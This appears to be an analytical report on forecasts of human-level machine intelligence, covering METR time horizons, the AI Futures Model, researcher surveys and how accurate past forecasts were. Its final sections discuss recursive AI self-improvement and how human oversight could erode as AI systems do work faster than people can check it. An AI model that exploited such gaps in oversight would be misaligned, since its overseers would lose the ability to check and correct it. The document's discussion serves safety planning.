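The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's own tasks, but only a third to a half as long on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon in METR's tests would mean about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the randomly picked ones.

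METR revised its tests in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most useful for AI research and development are getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. A forecast that extends the trend in checkable tasks therefore assumes that models' judgement will catch up or will not matter much.

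### How the AI Futures Model dates the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a mathematical model that predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, starting with the automated coder.

The original version began with METR's time horizons and reached a date in four steps:

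1. Take the present time horizon and the rate at which it is doubling.
2. Decide how long the horizon would have to be before a company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI.
3. Work out how much "effective compute" a model with that horizon would need. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training, adjusted upward when researchers find better methods.
4. Project how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the help that AI gives them. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required amount.

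A simpler calculation that ignores effective compute shows how strongly the answer depends on the first two steps. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes has to double a little over nine times to reach one year. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, from May 2026 to June 2029.

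But the doubling time may change. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a year of work in 25 months, by June 2028. If each took 10% more time, this would take 57 months, until early 2031. With shrinking doubling times, the length of the required horizon would also no longer matter much, because any number of further doublings would fit within 40 months.

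Forecasters disagree about which of these patterns to expect, and the full model is even more sensitive to this choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the one input that controls the pattern could move the full model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model uses 8 inputs instead of 33 and predicts that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

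The AI Futures Project shared some of these doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution, which they assume grows exponentially.

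Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates illustrate the method. He put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of the AI contribution at 5 months. The contribution is the uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, his estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

Estimates of present uplift vary widely. An experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 would bring the automated coder forward to autumn 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 would delay it until spring 2030. This range is fairly narrow given how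 much the estimates differ, which is one advantage of the method over using time horizons.

The doubling time is harder to estimate. The Anthropic surveys suggest that AI's contribution doubled roughly every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because the model in the second survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers. If he had used three and a half, his date would have been November 2027.

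METR's newer experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured people's speed instead of asking them how much faster they felt. METR gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 from changing the model alone. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, so the figure may not apply to a software engineer's whole job. It suggests, however, that uplift was still rising quickly in 2026.

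In its third method, the group assumes that the leading AI company's revenue will keep growing exponentially with a general index of AI ability, and estimates how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

AI Futures Project found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Eli Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his numbers.

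Each of the three authors then adjusted the model's output by judgement:

- Kokotajlo moved it one month earlier, because events had been following the *AI 2027* scenario at about 75% of its speed. His median was November 2027.
- Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60%, and his median was January 2029.
- Lifland moved it later to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. His median was January 2030.

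All three dates are based on the assumption that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they would be later if governments or companies deliberately slowed it.

### The revisions of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group shortened its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of the three versions of the model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

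The November update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect it to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. This is the group's closest milestone to HLMI, although it leaves out manual work.

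An automated coder should normally come before a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is only part of research. Halstead's and Lifland's August medians for the automated coder, 2029 and 2030, are therefore hard to reconcile with what they now expect in 2027, so those dates have presumably moved earlier too.

The forecasters used several methods to reach the new date. Simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, although the trend in self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The forecasters also took the full model's simulations, kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. This result deserves less weight because it comes from a small group of simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model was wrong about the present, its predictions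 for the following months may be wrong too. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

All of this depends heavily on METR's estimate, which concerns a single company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3, and much of the published report is blacked out. The update came out quickly because its authors considered it urgent, and it includes a warning that the calculations might contain errors.

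METR (2026) was more cautious about what existing systems could do. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it called the model a substantial step forward on tasks that are easy to check. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines, though not always by as much. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also predicted very rapid progress very soon.

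Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the autumn's change of mind was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace of work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress over the previous 18 months.

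### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts by date within each group. The early year is for a 10% chance and the late year is for a 90% chance, unless the cell gives another figure. A cell is empty if the headline results don't include that year.

| Forecast | Who answered | Milestone | Early year | Even chance | Late year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | | 2040 | 2075 |
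| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | | 2061 | |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | | 2060 | |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Part of the same group | FAOL | | 2164 | |
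| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 of the same group | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | |
| AI 2025 survey | People interested in AI forecasting | Every cognitive task | | 2030 | |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at a meeting | Over 90% of roles | 2030 (25%) | 2033 | |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
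| LEAP, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | | 2047 | |
| METR, February 2026 | One model | 99% of AI research and development | | About 2032 | |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
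| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | | Likely in 2027 | |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All the authors | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | | 35–65% before 2028 | |
| Patel, November 2026 | One person | Superintelligence | | By 2030 | |

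Some of the spread is due to the forecasts' age. Those from 2022 and earlier predate ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on the 2023 survey, now three years old, for researchers' views on HLMI.

Dates for an automated coder are earlier than most dates for HLMI because the definitions differ, and programming could be automated long before physical work such as an electrician's. Definitions explain much less of the difference between the broad forecasts. The safety leaders' question included physical work and the LEAP question did not, so the safety leaders should have given the later date, but theirs was 17 years earlier. Several of them said that leaving out physical jobs would have made their dates even earlier, in one case by one to three years. The LEAP definition is harder to meet in other ways, because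 the system must beat a very good professional, be on sale and convince half the panel. These conditions might add several years, but probably not 17.

The largest gap in the 2023 survey, the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, has even less to do with the abilities each requires. Part of it may come from the questionnaire, since Grace and colleagues note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

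The safety leaders and the LEAP experts answered within three months of each other and could read the same published evidence, so most of the difference between their forecasts seems to come from who is in each group. Background also matters among AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

The AI Futures forecasters use the same definition, data and model, but their forecasts still differ. In August, their median dates for the automated coder were only 26 months apart, but the years by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving ranged from 2030 to 2070. The range was this wide because Lifland and Halstead gave more weight to the possibility that the trend would stall or that the model had missed something important. Three months later, all of them changed their forecasts, and the biggest reason was a single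 report about one company.

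## How far can the forecasts be trusted?

Forecasts of HLMI are good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but weak evidence of when HLMI will arrive. The even-chance date from the largest survey shifts by decades with the wording of the question, and it also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Some shorter-range forecasts are starting to be checked against results. Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics.

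### From three answers to one curve

Each person who answered a question about dates in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which produced a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, with a long tail of late dates. Only two numbers set the curve's shape, so it usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. The aggregate forecast for any year is the mean of the probabilities that these curves give for that year.

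The table illustrates this with two imaginary respondents. A thinks HLMI is quite near, and B thinks it is far off. The table gives the number of years each thinks it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach a given probability, and shows two ways of combining their forecasts.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Respondent B | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Average of the years | 12.5 | 30 | 60 |
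| Average of the curves | About 6 | About 20 | About 80 |

At year 20, A gives a probability of 90% and B gives 10%, so the combined curve, which averages the two, reaches 50% at about that year. Yet neither of them gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by then, and the average of their medians is year 30. The combined 10% year depends almost entirely on A, because B gives HLMI hardly any chance of arriving in the first six years. In a real survey, a minority who expect HLMI very early can make the 10% year earlier in the same way.

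The team had a practical reason to average probabilities rather than years. Some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000 years. When the team averages probabilities, a person who answers "never" counts as about 0% in every year.

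Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with four changes. He fitted each person's answers with a curve that passes through all three points, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and showed how widely respondents disagreed. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The original HLMI curve reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110.

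Using better-fitting curves made almost no difference to the average forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable. Some were very poor, though. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%.

Using the median matters more. Suppose a third respondent, C, gives the same answers as B. The mean curve then reaches 50% at about year 32, when A's probability is almost 100% and B's and C's are 25%. The median curve follows B and C and reaches 50% at year 50, as if A had not replied. Whether that is better depends on whether the minority knows something the majority doesn't, which no formula can settle. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities.

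He combined HLMI and FAOL because people tend to quote only one of them. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also gave the much later FAOL date. A combined figure makes this kind of selection harder, but 2073 lies between two groups of answers that contradict each other, so it is not a date that researchers agree on.

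Showing the range of opinion is probably the most useful of the four changes. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely answered 17, while those who were asked how likely it was within a given number of years gave answers that implied 34. Respondents were randomly assigned one version of the question, so the two groups should have held similar views. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022 and don't know which version is more accurate.

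The gap looks less strange in the raw answers. People who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while people who gave probabilities gave a median of 30% for HLMI within 20 years. That is a difference of 20 percentage points about the same year, which is modest for such a hard question. Because the curves rise slowly, it becomes a difference of many years in the headline date.

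Nobody has established why respondents who gave probabilities and those who named years produced different forecasts. Those who gave probabilities for HLMI were offered 10, 20 and 40 years, and may have taken these as a hint about which dates were reasonable. Asking others for the year by which HLMI had a 90% chance of arriving may have suggested that it was bound to come. The effect also appears outside HLMI forecasts. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. Among those who named years, about 85% gave an earlier date.

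This effect matters less when comparing surveys, because AI Impacts used both versions each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. Opinion therefore probably did change between those surveys, whether or not the dates are accurate.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is much larger, at about 70 years, and has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues list several possible explanations, most of which can be roughly checked against the survey's numbers.

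Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If this explained the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, the FAOL curve would be the HLMI curve reduced by the chance of a disaster that stops AI research. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve does not reach even 20% until 2051, so researchers would have to put the chance of such a disaster by mid-century at 60% or more. By 2110, when the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve at 50%, the same calculation gives less than 40%. Science might recover from a disaster, but the chance that one has happened cannot fall over time, so disruption can explain at most some of the gap.

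Researchers are unlikely to have added 70 years because the word "occupation" reminded them of physical work. If it had, they should have named manual trades as the last to be automated, but their most common answers were desk and laboratory jobs. They also expected physical work to be easy to automate. They thought machines would fold laundry within ten years, and would wire a house before they could prove publishable theorems.

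Some respondents may have estimated when machines would take over all jobs, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it says the estimate for full automation of labor (FAOL) "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the wording of the question rules out. The distribution of answers also fits a misreading. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that FAOL probabilities formed large clusters near 0% and near 100%, but found no such split for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If researchers only disagreed about how fast AI would improve, both questions should have produced the split. It looks more as if some people took the FAOL question to be about what machines could do, and others took it to be about whether people would ever give up every job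 to them.

**Thinking of examples.** Before the FAOL question, people had to think of particular occupations. This may have reminded them of hard work they would otherwise have overlooked, in which case the FAOL date is more carefully considered and the HLMI date is too early. It may also have made them focus on the most extreme case. Asking some people about FAOL without the examples would test this, but any change to the questions makes it harder to compare surveys from different years.

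Respondents may think that a job is more than a list of tasks, because somebody has to decide what to do next and take responsibility for the whole. This could explain why they expect the automation of all jobs to come later than HLMI, but only if they overlooked deciding and coordinating when they read the HLMI question, since HLMI covers every task. The explanation therefore also suggests that the HLMI date is too early.

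A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered 20% of the distance in five years would need another 20 years for the rest at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. However, each person judged a single area, and HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level. The method also assumes a constant speed, although most respondents said they had seen progress accelerate.

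The best-supported explanation is that respondents misread the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) as one about adoption, and the examples may well have added to the effect. Neither explanation shows that 2047 is right. If changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move the answer by several decades, many respondents probably had no settled view of the date before reading the question.

### Who answered, and who didn't

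Critics of the 2023 survey often point to its 15% response rate. If the 85% who didn't reply think differently, the results don't represent the field. Katja Grace replied in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the expected rate is only about 10% when the invitation goes to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

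A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so who replied matters more than how many did. The team looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia.

Most of these differences should hardly affect the HLMI date, because the groups gave similar dates. The exception is researchers who studied in Asia, who expect HLMI 11 years earlier. Even if half the people contacted were in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date forward by only about a year, far less than the effects of wording.

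Grace and colleagues also give evidence against the suspicion that people with strong views completed the survey while others gave up. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The evidence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey.

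These checks cover only what the team could look up or ask. A researcher who thinks such forecasts are nonsense may be more likely to delete the invitation, and no public record would show that opinion. When AI Impacts let people say why they were declining the 2024 survey, 12 replied, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Grace accepts that some bias may remain, and suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether the extra respondents give different answers.

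She also concedes a more basic weakness: researchers' predictions are inconsistent, and they differ so much that most must be wrong. About one in thirteen respondents had trouble with the question format and rated an event less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The team removed those answers. Even a perfect sample wouldn't fix these problems, because it would only show what researchers think, and their expertise is in building AI rather than predicting it.

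Smaller polls have much worse samples. The AI 2025 survey recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. Its early date of 2030 may reflect the views of that newsletter's readers more than those of AI researchers in general.

### The panel's three scenarios

The LEAP panel avoids some of these problems because its organisers choose the members. But its first survey, in 2025, started a dispute about wording. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They then had to predict how many of their fellow panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality.

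One objection was that the slow scenario was fast. It included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, write songs as good as a major label's, and make coffee in some people's kitchens. Anyone who expected less had no scenario to choose, and calling this much progress "slow" may have made the other scenarios look more normal. The organisers replied that people were choosing the "best match", so those who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario. They had tried a version that also described current abilities, but a longer survey tires people and makes their answers worse.

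This objection is now weaker for mental work. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, but by autumn 2026 it was regularly doing so in mathematics. The objection still applies to the household robots, because a respondent who doubted them had no good option.

The other objection was that the organisers had reported a share of votes as a probability. They first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would call progress rapid. One panellist might be certain that 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer "23%", although the first sees no chance of clearly rapid progress. The organisers accepted the objection,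 and the report now gives the figure as a predicted share of the panel.

The panel's AGI forecast does not have this fault, because panellists give a probability directly, though it also depends on what they will say in future. In the same spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panellists for dates for the rapid scenario, so that they did not have to choose between three descriptions of a single year.

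### Forecasts against events

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI until it arrives or is long overdue, but many narrower forecasts can already be checked. The most striking failure was in mathematics. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these, was proved with AI in November 2026. According to Todd, AI had already solved another of them in September, and hundreds of other open problems by October.

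The survey question was strict, as the machine had to pick a problem from a list and solve it "without more input from humans". A proof in which mathematicians guided the AI would not count. Even so, it is hard to argue that the researchers were right about the pace. Their forecast had even moved later. In the survey of December 2024, less than two years before the first solution, the median answer was about 2054.

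Other groups' forecasts were better, but still not good. Experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, which is about 6% a year over 15 years if the chance is the same each year. Todd, a member of the panel, gave 7% by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

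An event with a 6% or 7% chance does sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. Forecasts on many different subjects are a better test, and the AI 2025 survey provides one. Epoch AI compared its median forecasts for the end of 2025, made about a year earlier, with the results:

| What people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
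| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

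The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by 20 points. Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure. Even with the correct figure, growth at the top of the range many of them assumed would have produced only about $19 billion.

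Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecasts were 60% for computer security, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error, a common measure of forecast accuracy, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but these results show little sign of it.

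The forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress even more. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, though the set has only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

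The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons fared similarly. In early May, METR's estimate for the Mythos preview came close to the 3.4 hours that the experts had expected for the end of 2026. Given the wide margins of error, AI had more or less reached that figure almost eight months early. Todd, who gives the panel's usual forecast as 3 hours, counts it as met in April. His own forecast was 6 hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

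Todd scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they predicted within six months took between six and 18. Todd himself had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores as rising in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

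Not every forecast was too low. Most people expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may be too high.

These results don't show that AI forecasts always predict dates that are too late, for two reasons. First, they all come from one period of unusually fast progress, and a single cause, such as better training methods, can make dozens of forecasts fail together, so they are far from being dozens of independent tests. Second, researchers have also erred in the other direction. They gave later expected dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, so progress on most of them had apparently been slower than expected by then. The 2016 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and its failure to arrive is consistent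 with that forecast.

### Do good benchmark forecasts make a good HLMI forecast?

A person can forecast benchmarks well and still be decades wrong about when HLMI will arrive. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected HLMI later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's date.

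The two groups disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about what the scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that HLMI is several decades away. Erdil could expect the same scores as Lifland and still give a much later date, because he thinks benchmarks are a poorer measure of progress towards HLMI. Benchmark results therefore cannot settle their disagreement, even if both men predict the results accurately.

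METR designed RE-Bench to measure how far AI can automate AI research, and by the end of 2025 the best model had passed the human experts' baseline. METR's doubts about the much stronger Mythos 5.2 suggest that passing this baseline is still far from automating the research itself. The benchmark consists of seven separate problems with quick, clear feedback, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code, many tasks at once, and no score to show whether an idea was any good.

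Revenue measures something closer to usefulness, and it grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. This is evidence that AI has become more useful. But customers pay for systems that help their staff, and HLMI requires machines that work unaided, so revenue could keep growing for years while people still do the work that machines cannot.

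Forecasters also have a poor record of guessing which ability will delay HLMI longest. In 2023, researchers expected machines to wire a house ten years before they solved a famous mathematical problem. HLMI could come much later than test scores suggest if the slowest ability is one that no benchmark measures, such as noticing that an experiment makes no sense. It could also come much earlier than most researchers have said, if progress on the abilities that now look slow is as sudden as it was in mathematics.

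## Why do safety planners treat HLMI as a turning point?

Safety planners decide which research, rules and safeguards should come first. Many of them treat HLMI as a turning point because they expect four changes once machines can do every task: machines will do AI research, people will lose the influence that comes from being needed, mistakes will become harder to correct, and machines will be able to do the safety work itself. Critics reply that none of these changes has to happen at HLMI, since some could come much earlier and others might never come.

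### Progress that feeds on itself

Machines that can do every task can do AI research. This is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, applied to a company's research staff instead of a single machine. A company can hire only so many good researchers, and each takes decades to educate. Once an AI can do the job, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. The copies find better ways to build AI, the next AI is a better researcher, and progress speeds up.

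Whether AI progress keeps speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose research goes twice as fast each time AI doubles in ability. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If each doubling needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

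The main objection is that research needs more than researchers. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list several bottlenecks. Some abilities may require data that come only from dealing with people and the physical world. Computing power is limited and expensive. Researchers also crowd around popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to breakthroughs. One slow step can hold back a whole project. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments to run, infinitely fast thinkers would only finish it twice as fast. They could finish it ten times as fast only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time.

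AI researchers' views of the past decade give this objection some support. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If research effort mattered less than computing, multiplying effort alone may speed progress less than the argument assumes. However, so many respondents answered "0%" or "100%" that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

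A believer in the feedback loop can answer that AI researchers might ease the bottleneck by designing experiments that need less computing power, or by getting better at choosing which ones to run. The premise doesn't require an explosion either. If AI doubles the pace of progress, work that planners meant to spread over ten years has to fit into five. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a speedup close to that for one company. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, called AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous but thought that it might not even work.

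### Losing the influence of being needed

Today, people can obstruct a project by refusing to work on it. Engineers can resign, officials can refuse to sign, and soldiers can disobey. A company that uses AI also needs staff to check the results before anyone relies on them. Under the strict definition of HLMI, machines would do all of this work better and more cheaply, including the checking, so a project could go ahead even if people refused to work on it.

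Some of this influence could disappear well before HLMI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave this an even chance by the end of 2032. Five people could check very little of such a company's work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a larger company, has warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its Claude models do more of its work, and that those processes could become hard for people to understand and control.

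Kapoor and Narayanan object that this confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. Their example is a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Part of the definition describes capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems. Another part describes permissions that people could withhold, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to supervise AI because deploying it without enough oversight is bad for business, and they want regulation wherever that incentive is too weak.

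The distinction is sound, but withholding power from machines gets harder as they become more capable. If a machine does in one minute what a person needs an hour to check, a company that checks everything needs 60 checkers for each machine. A competitor that checks one result in a hundred can work much faster. Every company might prefer that they all check carefully, but still be afraid to be the only one that does.

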